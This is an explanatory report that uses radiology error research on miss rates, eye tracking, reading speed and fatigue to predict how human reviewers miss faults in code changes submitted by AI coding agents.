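# What radiology error research predicts about humans reviewing AI agent code changes

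## The two tasks and how their errors are measured

Radiology error research is the study of how often and why trained readers of medical images fail to report abnormalities that the images show. *A Review of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (Waite, Farooq and colleagues, 2020) traces it to 1949, when Garland found that radiologists misread 33% of abnormal films, judged against a consensus of experts. Later researchers tracked readers' eye movements, timed the readers and varied how often abnormalities appeared, mostly to find out when readers miss them.

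Code review is a broadly similar task, in which a programmer reads a proposed change to shared code and looks for faults before it is added. More and more of these changes come from agents, AI systems that carry out a programming task over many steps and submit the resulting code. Researchers know much less about what code reviewers miss than about what radiologists miss, so radiology is a natural place to look for predictions. How far to trust those predictions depends on how similar the two tasks are.

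### Reading a mammogram and reviewing a pull request

A screening mammogram is an X-ray of the breast of a woman who has no symptoms. The reader looks for masses, specks of calcium and distorted tissue. Overlapping normal tissue can hide or imitate any of these. Many clinics now add tomosynthesis, which produces a stack of images of thin slices through the breast for the reader to scroll through. A code reviewer works from a pull request, a proposed code change that someone must accept before it merges into the shared code. It contains a written description and a diff, which shows the lines added, removed or altered. The reviewer can also open the surrounding code and can usually see whether the project's automatic tests passed.

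In a screening trial in Oslo, readers spent a median of 25 to 28 seconds on a normal two-dimensional mammogram and about a minute with tomosynthesis, according to *Discordant and false-negative interpretations at digital breast tomosynthesis*. The twelve readers in *Evaluating artificial intelligence-generated synthesized mammography as a standalone alternative to digital mammography* were slower, with medians of 46 and 109.5 seconds.

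Nobody has comparable figures for agent pull requests from repository records, because those records only show when someone opened, reviewed or merged a change. They don't separate reading time from waiting time, so a change that merged in 20 minutes may have been read for all of that time or not at all. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the median agent pull request merged about 20 minutes after opening in May 2025 and two to three hours after opening by early 2026. The median for human pull requests rose from about five hours to eight.

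The verdicts differ too. American mammogram readers use BI-RADS, a numbered scale on which 1 and 2 mean nothing looks suspicious. BCSC's *Performance Measures*, a US research consortium's benchmarks for breast screening, counts categories 0, 3, 4 and 5 as abnormal, and 4 and 5 carry a recommendation for biopsy. Every reading can therefore be classed as either flagged or passed.

On GitHub, the site that hosts most of the projects in these studies, a reviewer can approve a pull request, request changes, or comment without deciding. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, examined 11,429 reviews of agent pull requests by 400 people. Approvals made up 30 to 37% of the reviews and requests for changes 6 to 11%, depending on whether they counted each reviewer's earlier or later reviews. The rest, well over half, were comments. A comment can be a serious objection or a thank-you,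 so counting flags requires reading the comments.

The last comparison is how errors are discovered. A flagged mammogram leads to further images and, if suspicion remains, to a biopsy, which shows fairly quickly whether the woman has cancer. If the reader passes the mammogram as clean, researchers can only wait to see whether a cancer appears. *Performance measures of 8,169,869 examinations in the National Breast Cancer Screening Program*, an analysis of screening in Taiwan, counts a reading as a false negative if the reader passed the image and the woman was diagnosed with cancer within 12 months. Cancers found between a negative screen and the next scheduled one are called interval cancers. Follow-up can still miss errors. Wolfe (2016) notes in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* that a patient with a missed cancer may leave the clinic without the researcher ever learning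 of the error.

In code, follow-up consists of bug reports and later fixes. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, searched for fixes to the same files within 30 days of 4,505 merged agent pull requests and found a candidate for 22.9% of them. Human annotators and a language model then checked whether each candidate repaired a problem the earlier change had introduced, which left 4.5% of the merges with a verified fix. Half of all first fixes in the 30 days arrived within a week. In the same repositories over the same period, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agent merges as for human ones.

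The 4.5% figure underestimates the share of merges that contained faults, because it omits faults that surfaced later, were fixed in a different file, or haven't been noticed yet. It is also not a miss rate, because many of those changes may have had no human reviewer.

False alarms are also harder to measure in code review. A radiologist can learn from a biopsy that a flag was a false alarm, but when a code reviewer requests a change, the author usually makes it and nobody checks whether the original code would have failed.

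### Four outcomes and two numbers

Suppose that every case either contains a fault or does not, and that the reader either flags it or passes it. There are then four outcomes:

| | Reader flags the case | Reader passes the case |
|---|---|---|
| Fault present | Hit | Miss |
| No fault | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of faulty cases that the reader flags, and the miss rate is the share of faulty cases that the reader passes. Specificity is the share of clean cases that the reader passes, and the false alarm rate is the share of clean cases that the reader flags. Prevalence is the share of all cases that contain the fault.

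The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) published US benchmarks for tomosynthesis screening of 87.4% sensitivity, 92.2% specificity and 5.8 cancers found per 1,000 examinations. At those rates, about 66 of every 10,000 examinations involve cancer, of which readers flag 58 and miss 8. Readers also raise about 775 false alarms among the other 9,934, so only about one in fourteen flagged women has cancer. A reader who called every examination normal without looking would be right 99.3% of the time.

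This is why error rates mean little without their denominators. Garland's 33% was a share of abnormal films. Waite and colleagues put the diagnostic error rate in ordinary practice at about 4% of all readings, which is consistent with Garland's figure because most of the studies read are normal.

Hit and false alarm rates still mix two things, namely how well the reader can tell faulty cases from clean ones and how readily the reader flags. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions under uncertainty, separates them. In its simplest form, each case gives the reader some degree of suspicion. Clean cases produce a bell curve of suspicion, faulty cases produce a second bell curve of the same width further along the scale, and the reader flags everything above some cut-off. Then:

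d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those peaks. A higher c means fewer flags.

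If we treat the US benchmarks as one reader's rates, z(0.874) is about 1.15 and z(0.078) is about −1.42, which gives a d′ of about 2.6 and a c of about 0.14. A second reader with the same eyesight, training and d′ might want more evidence before flagging, with a c of 0.6. That reader's hit rate would be about 75% and the false alarm rate about 3%. In the same 10,000 examinations, misses would double from 8 to about 16, while false alarms would drop from 775 to about 300.

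Countries probably differ in this way. *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography* cites an older comparison in which 1.4% of women were called back after a first screen in the Netherlands and 15% in the United States. Differences in cancer rates or skill are unlikely to explain a tenfold gap.

Wolfe points out that psychologists often use "sensitivity" for d′, while doctors use it for the hit rate. In this report, it always means the hit rate.

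For code review, d′ and c can't be calculated from repository records, because they need counts from all four cells and the records don't contain them. An approval rate depends on the prevalence of defects, reviewers' discriminability and their criterion, so a rise in approvals could mean better code, reviewers who are less able to tell defective code from sound code, or more lenient reviewers. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their data include no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code. The cleanest remedy is an experiment that gives reviewers some changes with deliberately planted defects and some clean changes that they might wrongly flag.

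### How often a human looks at agent code

In programmes like England's, two readers independently examine every screening mammogram, according to *Take a break*, so there is little need to ask whether anyone read the image. With agent pull requests, the first thing to ask is whether anyone read the code.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, counted recorded reviews in AIDev, a large dataset of pull requests by coding agents on GitHub, collected in 2025. They looked at 33,596 agent pull requests in projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's marker of popularity. They then compared agent and human pull requests in the repositories that had both. The shares below come from their counts and are shares of all pull requests in each group.

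| Recorded review | Agent pull requests, all repositories (33,596) | Agent pull requests, shared repositories (9,616) | Human pull requests, shared repositories (5,574) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Agents only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Humans only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Humans and agents | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| **Any human** | **15.9%** | **30.1%** | **30.8%** |

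So 84.1% of the agent pull requests had either no recorded review or review by agents only. (The running text of the paper puts mixed review at 40.34% of reviewed agent pull requests; the counts give 31.09%.)

The 84% figure is an imperfect measure of inspection. A maintainer can read a diff closely and merge it without commenting, and Duma and colleagues stress that a missing record does not prove a missing inspection. A recorded human comment does not prove an inspection either, because 28% of the human comments on agent pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as an order to fix a failing check. In the shared repositories, the gap between agent and human authors nearly disappears, so much of the 84% seems to reflect which projects accept agent code rather than leniency towards it.

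More recent data suggest more human review. Agarwal and colleagues followed 2,860 repositories up to February 2026 and found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12%, slightly below the human figure of about 14%. They counted only merged changes, and they counted the author as a possible reviewer, so a pull request could count as reviewed when its author was the only reviewer. Averaged over projects and the whole period, the author was the only human in the thread for 40.1% of agent pull requests, against 21.5% of human ones. Similarly, in the data behind *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026), the submitter also merged the change in 77.5% of merged agent pull requests and 57.6% of merged human ones.

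Agarwal and colleagues show that independent review can look either more or less common for agent code than for human code, depending on how we classify a developer who asks an agent for a change and then reads the result. That developer could count as an independent reader or as an author checking their own work. Radiology doesn't help us choose, because radiologists have no part in causing the tumours they look for.

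This limits what radiology can predict, because its miss rates apply only to cases that somebody reads. If reviewers matched the 87.4% sensitivity of the US mammogram readers but looked at only 15.9% of pull requests, and faults were spread evenly across all pull requests, they would catch about 14% of the faults. This calculation is only illustrative, but it suggests that in some projects the share of pull requests reviewed matters more than how well they are reviewed.

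### When a radiology result should carry over

When a human reads the change, the comparison with radiology depends on four conditions: the reader is searching for faults, faults are uncommon, feedback is slow or absent, and the reader decides when to stop. Wolfe describes screening in these terms, as a search for rare targets, with partial feedback at best, in complex images that stay in view until the expert moves on. Older laboratory studies of vigilance differed in that people watched for signals that came and went.

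A code reviewer decides when to stop reviewing. The code stays on the screen, and the reviewer can approve it after five seconds or after an hour.

It is less certain whether the reviewer is searching. Someone who opens a diff to see roughly what changed and then approves it has not searched the way a radiologist does, so results about search should not describe that person well.

Rarity depends on what counts as a fault. NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026) reports that screening in England found 19,291 cancers among 2.15 million women in 2024/25, or 9 per 1,000. Wolfe gives three or four per 1,000 for North America. The verified-fix rate for agent merges is several times higher, at 45 per 1,000, and the true prevalence of faults is higher still by an unknown amount. Awkward names and clumsy structure are surely even more common. The rarity condition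 best fits subtle defects in code that compiles, passes the existing tests and looks correct. If rarity raises the miss rate in code review as it does in radiology, the effect should be strongest for these defects.

Feedback on code can come in days, rather than the months or years it takes for a mammogram, but it has to reach the person who approved the change. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the same agent opened 69.6% of the verified fixes to merged agent changes. A reviewer who approved the original may never see the fix, or may take it for a routine pull request. None of these studies measured how often reviewers learn of their misses.

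The two tasks also differ, in some ways greatly. A code reviewer has to understand the code as well as see it. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (Davila and Nunes, 2021) describes brain-imaging work in which regions associated with language and mathematics became more active during review. Radiologists also interpret what they see, but a tumour occupies a place in the image. A code reviewer can read a faulty line correctly and find nothing wrong until they work out what happens when, for example, a list is empty.

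Code can also be tested by running it. The closest equivalent in screening is calling the woman back for more images, which requires another visit and causes her some anxiety. Tests take little effort to run and often finish before the reviewer starts. They should make the reviewer's job easier overall, but they catch the obvious faults first, so the faults left for the reviewer are rarer and harder to see.

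The parts of a program depend on one another, so the fault may be outside the diff. Suppose an agent changes a function to return seconds instead of milliseconds. Every altered line is correct, but the program fails in a file the agent didn't touch, which still expects milliseconds. A reviewer reading the diff won't find this failure unless they think to check what other code calls the function. A radiologist can need earlier images or a patient's history, but mostly searches within the images.

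Code review has purposes besides finding faults. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) sorted 278,790 review conversations into nine types. These include defect detection, but also making code easier to maintain, asking why the author chose an approach, and passing on knowledge of the system. A reviewer who does these other things well may still miss the bug. To measure a hit rate, an experimenter therefore has to count only the comments that identify the fault.

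## Not seen, not recognised, or wrongly dismissed: three ways to miss a fault

A miss rate shows how often reviewers miss faults, but not why. One reviewer might approve a faulty pull request without opening the file that contains the fault, while another reads the faulty line, pauses over it and decides it is fine. Each counts as one miss, but a reminder to open every file could have helped only the first reviewer. Miss rates for chest X-rays had the same limitation, and in the 1970s researchers began recording radiologists' eye movements to find out why they missed abnormalities.

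### What radiologists' eyes did before a miss

Only the fovea, a small area at the centre of the retina, gives sharp vision, so people have to point their eyes at a detail to inspect it. The eyes jump from place to place, pausing between jumps. An eye tracker records where each pause, or fixation, falls and how long it lasts.

Kundel and Nodine tracked radiologists' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules, small lumps that may be cancer. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) describes how Kundel and Nodine sorted the misses. They counted a radiologist as having looked at a nodule if the gaze fell within 2.8 degrees of it, about 3 cm on a screen 60 cm away.

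| Type of miss | What the gaze record showed | What presumably went wrong | Share of misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search error | No fixation on the nodule | The reader never inspected it | About 30% |
| Recognition error | A look shorter than 600 milliseconds | The reader did not pick it out from the background | About 25% |
| Decision error | A look longer than 600 milliseconds | The reader picked it out but judged it harmless | About 45% |

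So in about 70% of misses, the reader had looked at the nodule. If the misses behind Garland's 33% split the same way, readers of 100 abnormal films would miss 10 because they never looked at the abnormality, 8 after a glance and 15 after a longer look. Making every reader look everywhere could prevent at most 10 of those 33 misses, and probably fewer, because some readers would look at the abnormality and still pass the film.

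The 600 millisecond cut-off is the weakest part of this scheme because it is arbitrary. A reader can recognise a nodule and dismiss it in less time than that, or look at it for longer without recognising it. Brunyé and colleagues also describe a follow-up study in which looking for more than 300 milliseconds did not improve recognition but did improve decisions. If recognition is over by 300 milliseconds, some of the misses that Kundel and Nodine called recognition errors were decision errors.

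Search errors aren't clear-cut either, because people can notice things they don't look at directly. Waite and colleagues report that radiologists looking for nodules on CT scans, which are stacks of X-ray slices, looked directly at only 27 to 69% of the lung tissue and relied on peripheral vision for the rest. Experts can also detect subtle abnormalities in an image shown for only a quarter of a second.

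The division has at least been useful outside medicine. *What Do People See in a Twenty-Second Glimpse of Bivariate Vector Field* (2019) applied it to people reading scientific charts. The task looked simple, so the researchers expected few decision errors, but they were wrong.

### Why quoted miss rates range from 4% to 33%

Garland's 33% error rate is higher than the everyday 4% mostly because it is a share of abnormal films, while the 4% is a share of all readings. The two rates would agree if one reading in eight contained an abnormality and readers raised no false alarms, because a third of an eighth is about 4%.

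Reported error rates also vary with what researchers count as an error. Waite and colleagues give rates of 13% to 90% for academic departments, depending on this definition, the type of image and the experimental conditions. Many errors are minor, and at most 32% were serious enough to change a patient's treatment, a share that varied with the setting.

The word "perceptual" causes a similar confusion. Waite and colleagues call an error perceptual whenever the radiologist fails to report a visible abnormality, and they put such errors at 42 to 80% of all errors of interpretation. Their range includes nodules the reader looked at for a long time and dismissed, so it can't be compared with Kundel and Nodine's 30% for search errors.

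### Looking at code and understanding it

Programmers also leave parts of the code unread. In *Correlates of Programmer Efficacy and Their Link to Experience* (2023), the most efficient programmers had looked at only 69% of the words and symbols in a piece of code by the end of a task, skipping what they took to be irrelevant. This is usually sensible, but the paper mentions earlier work in which experts missed obvious syntax errors that novices consistently noticed.

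The 600 millisecond cut-off makes little sense for code, because it may be long enough to read a short condition but not to work out what the condition does for every possible value. The three types therefore need slightly different definitions. A reviewer has not seen a fault if they never looked at the relevant code. They have not recognised it if they read the code but never worked out the case in which it fails. They have wrongly dismissed it if they noticed the problem but decided it was harmless or intended.

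With these definitions, an eye tracker can identify unseen faults but can't reliably tell the other two types apart. *Challenging the Eye-Mind Link Hypothesis* (2025) compared students who found the faulty line in a program with students who flagged the wrong one. Heat maps of where the two groups looked were nearly the same, so some students may have looked close to the error and still blamed another line. The evidence is weak because a statistical test found a difference between the groups in two of the three exercises.

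What people do can be more revealing than where they look. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to produce short Python functions with a coding agent. Participants could read, run and edit the code, and had to get it through an automatic check. In 71 of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that the check did not catch. Participants fixed 28 of these defects and left 43 in place. The researchers traced how far each person got:

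| Where the checking broke down | Defects left in place |
|---|---|
| The person relied on the required automatic check | 6 |
| The person checked only in a general way, for example by asking the agent to "check" the code | 23 |
| The person tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect | 5 |
| The person produced evidence of the defect but did not see what it meant | 5 |
| The person recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

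In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced any evidence that could have exposed the defect. Participants mostly didn't know that anything was wrong, and in 79% of the failures they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

This looks quite different from the chest X-rays, where the largest group of misses came after a long look. In code, the most common problem may be failing to recognise the fault, because the reader has to think of the input that reveals it. The comparison is rough, because Dissanayake and colleagues studied people directing an agent rather than reviewing a diff, and only 7 of the 36 called themselves advanced programmers.

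Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of that gap is surely time spent repairing the defect after finding it. General measures of gaze, such as fixations per minute, did not reliably distinguish catches from misses.

### Files at the end of the diff

Unseen faults should be most common in the files that reviewers reach last. GitHub and similar tools list changed files alphabetically, and reviewers tend to start at the top. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a file's position affects which defects reviewers find. The researchers asked 106 people, 72 of them software developers, to review a change of five short Java files. They planted one defect in the first file and another in the last, and swapped the two files for about half of the participants. None of the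 participants knew in advance that there were defects.

One of the defects was a wrong boundary in a condition. When its file came first, 34 of 56 participants (61%) found it, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when its file came last.

The paper's headline figure is that reviewers had 64% lower odds of finding this defect in the last file than in the first. Odds are the number who found it divided by the number who didn't, which was 34/22 (1.55) for the first file and 18/32 (0.56) for the last. The probability of finding the defect fell less, from 61% to 36%, a drop of 25 percentage points, or about 41%.

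The other defect was a missing `break`, the statement that stops a program from continuing into the next branch of a list of options. Participants found it 52% of the time in the first file and 43% in the last, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A missing `break` may stand out because the branches around it have one, while a wrong boundary only shows up when the reader compares the code with its documentation, but two defects are too few to tell whether this explanation is right.

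Many participants probably read the faulty condition in the last file, but less carefully, so the extra misses shouldn't all be treated as unseen faults. The last file was on participants' screens for an average of 6.09 minutes, compared with 8.58 minutes for the first, and six minutes is plenty of time to read about 45 lines. Most participants didn't notice the effect, as 73% said the position of the boundary defect had made no difference to them.

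Faults seem more likely to go unseen in larger pull requests. In *Does Order Matter*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) looked at 330,343 merged pull requests with at least two files, from 182 projects. For each file, they checked whether the next pull request to change it was a bug fix. This was true of 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of files in 30th position.

This is a correlation, and a tiny one (r = 0.022). Position 30 exists only in very large pull requests, which differ from small ones in many ways, and alphabetical order tends to put certain kinds of file, such as tests, near the end. The measure of bugs is also very loose, because the researchers identified fixes from words such as "fix", "error" and "fail" in change descriptions, and more than half of all files qualified. When Takerngsaksiri and colleagues had possible fixes to agent code checked, only about a fifth were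 found to repair a problem that the earlier change had introduced.

The results on comments are more useful here. Each extra file in a pull request was associated with 8.7% lower odds that any given file would receive a comment. If that rate holds, a file in a 15-file pull request has about 60% lower odds of a comment than a file in a five-file one. A reviewer may read a file carefully without commenting on it, but reviewers probably don't read every file in a large change as closely as they would in a small one.

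### Code that carries an AI label

Reviewers might make up for some of this by checking an agent's code more carefully. Of the 239 practitioners surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 65% said they initially trust AI-written pull requests less than human ones, and 61% said they require more evidence before approving them.

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tested this by tracking the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. Humans had written all of the code, but seven passages were labelled as the work of a made-up AI tool for some participants and unlabelled for others. Any difference in how people read those passages therefore came from the label, not the code.

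Participants looked longer at the labelled passages. The effect was negligible for short, simple passages and largest for a 25-line passage, where the label added about 15 seconds, or 60%. But the length of the jumps between fixations did not change. Khojah and colleagues treat short jumps as a sign of close, line-by-line reading, so they conclude that participants spent more time on the labelled code without reading it more thoroughly.

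The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not measure whether anyone found them, so we don't know whether the extra time was useful. Some of that time may not have been a response to AI authorship, because the label also included the instruction that had supposedly produced the code. Fourteen participants used this instruction in their review, and some went back and forth between it and the code.

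Other experiments don't settle the question. In *An Eye for Trust* (2026), participants put more visual effort into checking outputs and errors when GitHub's Copilot helped them than when a peer did. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) measured decisions instead of gaze. Its 385 participants accepted or rejected a suggested revision, which was wrong in some cases. Labelling the revision as AI-written or human-written had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, but more complex code led them to accept more of the wrong revisions.

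These experiments suggest that an AI label makes people look for longer, but there isn't yet good evidence that it helps them find more faults.

### Code that looks tidy

Agent code usually has sensible names, consistent formatting and comments, which could make its faults harder to recognise or make reviewers quicker to excuse something odd. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the study people most often cite for this, scored how closely the new functions in each pull request resembled functions already in the project. In the one project examined, the average score for agent pull requests was 1.87 times the human average, which suggests that agents often rewrote existing code instead of reusing it.

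Huang and colleagues then used a program to classify the emotions in review comments from a larger set of Python projects. Comments on agent pull requests showed less anger and disgust than comments on human ones, and were more often neutral or joyful. The researchers suggest that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant.

That may be true, but they didn't measure it. Reviewers may see no point in getting angry with a machine. Duma and colleagues found that many of the comments are just instructions to an agent, and a request to fix a failing check will usually sound neutral however carefully the person has read the code. Huang and colleagues also didn't test whether reviewers noticed the duplicated functions. Their study shows only that reviewers write about agent code more calmly, so GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* goes too far in citing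 it as evidence that reviewers feel better about approving that code.

### One wrong boundary, missed three ways

The boundary defect in the file-position experiment shows how the three types of miss differ. The function is called `getSaleDiscountRate`, and its documentation promises a 10% discount to customers at membership levels 2 to 4. The code gives the discount under this condition:

`if (membershipLevel > 2 && membershipLevel < 5)`

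Customers at level 2 get nothing, because 2 is not greater than 2. Suppose an agent submitted this function with tests for levels 1, 3 and 5. All the tests would pass, and three reviewers could each miss the fault for a different reason.

Ana never sees the fault, which is in a file near the end of a 30-file pull request. She reads the first dozen files closely, finds no problems and approves the whole change. Spending twice as long on those dozen files would not have helped her find it.

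Ben reads the function but doesn't recognise the fault. The name is clear, the condition has a lower and an upper limit, and the numbers look close to those in the documentation. He never asks what a customer at level 2 would pay. If he looked at the line for ten seconds, the miss would count as a decision error under Kundel and Nodine's rule, even though he didn't know there was anything to decide.

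Carla does work out that level 2 gets no discount. But she vaguely remembers a plan to drop that discount, so she assumes the documentation is out of date and approves the change. She could look at the line for another minute without changing her mind. She needs to ask someone whether the plan went ahead.

In its guide to reviewing agent code, GitHub tells reviewers to "Trace it, don't just scan it", by following a value from input to output and checking cases such as zero, the maximum and an empty list. This is good advice for Ben, but it doesn't help Ana unless she opens the file, or Carla, who has already traced the code.

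How often reviewers miss such boundary errors varies. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed one, a `<=` that should have been `<`, in only 8% of attempts. In the file-position experiment, 61% of participants found the discount error when it was in the first file. Neither figure can be generalised to all boundary errors.

### Which defects longer looking should catch

If the three-way division holds for code, reviewers should tend to miss different kinds of defects at different stages. The table is an inference from the evidence above, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

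| Stage | Defects most likely to slip through | Does looking longer help? |
|---|---|---|
| Not seen | Faults in the last files of a large pull request, or in unchanged code that the diff doesn't show | Yes, if the reviewer opens the right file |
| Not recognised | Wrong boundaries, unhandled empty inputs and missing permission checks in tidy code | Only if the reviewer uses the time to work through a case that fails |
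| Wrongly dismissed | Odd-looking code with a plausible excuse, such as a skipped test or an ignored error | Very little, unless the reviewer also gets new information |

Radiology research gives some reason to doubt that looking at more of the material is enough to prevent missed faults. Waite and colleagues describe a study in which students who learned to view chest X-rays in a systematic order inspected more of each image than untrained students, but were no better at interpreting it. The study did not test experienced radiologists, but the result is what we would expect if readers have already looked at most of the abnormalities they miss.

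If reviewers lowered their criterion and flagged code on less evidence, they would catch more of the faults they now notice and excuse, but they would also raise more false alarms. Carla would have left a comment asking about level 2. A lower criterion would not directly help Ana or Ben, because neither of them suspected anything.

An experiment could test this by planting defects of all three kinds, along with clean changes to measure false alarms. One group of reviewers would work as usual. A second group would have to open every file and keep it on screen for a minimum time. A third would have to write down what certain functions return for boundary inputs, without being told which ones are faulty.

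The minimum time should help mostly with defects in late files. It should help less with wrong boundaries in files that reviewers already read, and hardly at all with defects that have a plausible excuse. Writing down boundary values should catch more of the wrong boundaries than the extra time does. Afterwards, the researchers could show reviewers each defect they missed and ask whether they had noticed it. The answers would help to separate people like Ben from people like Carla, although such memories are unreliable. If the minimum time improved detection of all three kinds of defect equally, the division would be of little use for code review.

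## Speed, volume and time on task

Code reviewers are mostly under pressure to speed up, whereas a required minimum time per file would slow them down. Radiologists have faced similar pressure. The number of images one group of hospital radiologists had to interpret rose from 2.9 per minute of the working day in 1999 to 16.1 in 2010.

On a busy day, a radiologist may miss findings because they have too little time for each case, or because they have been reading for so long that their attention slips. A break might help with tiredness, but it leaves less time for the remaining cases.

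### Reading at twice the usual speed

The most direct test of speed is an experiment with five radiologists. The researchers measured how long each one normally took to report a CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis. Each radiologist then read 12 scans at their normal speed and 12 of similar difficulty twice as fast. They made 6 major misses in 60 readings at normal speed (10%) and 16 in 60 at double speed (27%).

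Four of the five radiologists missed more when hurried, and the fifth missed slightly less. With so few radiologists, the size of the effect is very uncertain. The comparison covers only misses, not false alarms, so we can't tell whether hurrying made them worse at distinguishing abnormal scans from normal ones or just less willing to flag a scan as abnormal.

More time helps only up to a point. In a laboratory study of chest X-rays, readers missed fewer cancers when they had four seconds than when they had one second or less, but they did about as well with four seconds as with unlimited time. They noticed obvious cancers in a quarter of a second and sometimes missed subtle ones however long they looked.

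Records from ordinary practice are harder to interpret, because difficult scans take longer and also produce more errors. AuntMinnie's *Neuroradiology exam reading errors slow workflow, boost shift volume* reports that longer reading times were associated with 1.18 times the odds of an error, but this doesn't mean that reading faster would prevent errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020) describes a London study that partly avoided this problem by comparing each scan containing a miss with a similar scan reported by the same person. The 27 CT scans with misses took an average of 25.8 minutes, and the comparison scans took 25.0. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect of speed.

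### Late in the shift

Errors seem to be more common late in long shifts. *Effect of shift schedule and volume on interpretive accuracy* covered 2,922,377 examinations at a company whose radiologists read scans remotely. Checks found major errors in 4,294 of them (0.15%), on average 8.97 hours into the shift.

Shifts with an error were also busier, averaging 13 examinations an hour compared with 11 in shifts without one. Some of this difference would appear even if volume had no effect on accuracy. If every examination had a 0.15% chance of an error, a shift of 100 examinations would have a 14% chance of at least one error, and a shift of 150 would have a 20% chance.

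Other studies tested the same radiologists before and after a day's work and found them worse at detecting fractures and lung nodules afterwards. Night work may be harder still. AuntMinnie's *Night shifts take a toll on radiologist performance* (2018) describes 12 radiologists who performed worse after overnight shifts despite spending 45% longer on each case. The effect of night work varies a lot between people, though. In another study, 10 of 32 junior radiologists made fewer errors at night than during the day.

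Some radiologists want limits on caseloads and shift lengths. Opponents accept that accuracy must fall at some workload, but point out that nobody knows what that workload is, or whether it is the same for different readers and types of scan. A limit could also lengthen shifts if radiologists had to read the same number of scans more slowly. The evidence doesn't support any particular limit, nor does it show that current workloads are safe.

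### Reversing the order for the second reader

The largest test of fatigue took place in the English breast screening programme, where two readers examine each woman's mammograms. Both usually work through a batch of about 35 women in the same order. If readers become less alert as they go, both will be least alert for the same women. As a remedy, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested having one reader work through the batch in reverse order.

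The trial involved 360 readers at 46 centres and 1,194,147 women. Software randomly assigned each of 37,688 batches to be read in the same order by both readers or in opposite orders. Readers could see which direction they were reading in, so both readers went backwards in some of the same-order batches, which kept them from working out which group a batch belonged to.

| | Opposite orders | Same order |
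|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 596,642 | 597,505 |
| Cancers detected | 5,272 (0.88%) | 5,212 (0.87%) |
| Women called back for tests | 4.14% | 4.17% |
| Readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% |

Reversing the order made no detectable difference. The researchers had hoped to find one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 points, so an effect that large is unlikely. They also found no benefit in the first and last five cases of each batch, where any difference in alertness should have been greatest.

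Second readers could often look up the first reader's decision, but this probably doesn't explain the results, which were almost identical at the 16 centres that hid the decision.

The simplest explanation is that the readers' detection didn't decline within a batch. A first reader was about as likely to detect a cancer in the 40th case as in the first. But the share of women they wanted to call back fell over the batch, from 6.4% to 4.6%. These results are evidence against a simple fatigue account, in which tired readers overlook more cancers.

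But a batch takes only 20 to 30 minutes, so the trial provides little evidence about a whole day's work. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, used the same data to follow readers through as many as 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. They measured sensitivity by including cancers found within three years of a negative screen. Sensitivity did not fall, while the average time per case dropped from 73.7 to 55.1 seconds and the share of women called back from 4.66% to 3.24%.

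In signal detection terms, the readers' discriminability stayed about the same and their criterion rose. The higher criterion may have led to few additional missed cancers because the readers began by flagging very weak signs, most of which were harmless. We don't know whether code reviewers start out as cautious. If they already flag only fairly clear problems, a similar rise in their criterion would make them miss more faults.

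The readers also chose when to take breaks, so the longest sessions may come from people who were not yet tired.

### Where detection did fall

Results from a longer, more laborious task are less reassuring. Obaro, Plumb and colleagues (2019), in *Computed tomographic colonography*, studied 5,191 scans in which seven radiologists searched the colon for polyps, growths that can become cancerous. They found confirmed polyps or cancers in 12.3% of the first scans they read each day, but in 7.6% of scans from the fifth onwards. The odds of finding one fell by 7% with each further scan.

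Radiologists may have read urgent scans first, which would explain some of the decline, although both hospitals normally read scans in date order. Radiologists at one hospital also sped up during the day, but at the other, reading time for normal scans stayed constant. Obaro and colleagues report that the decline was consistent across both hospitals, so speed can't easily explain all of it.

These colon scans took about half an hour each, compared with around a minute for a mammogram. A substantial pull request takes closer to the time of a colon scan, so the mammography results may underestimate how much fatigue affects code reviewers.

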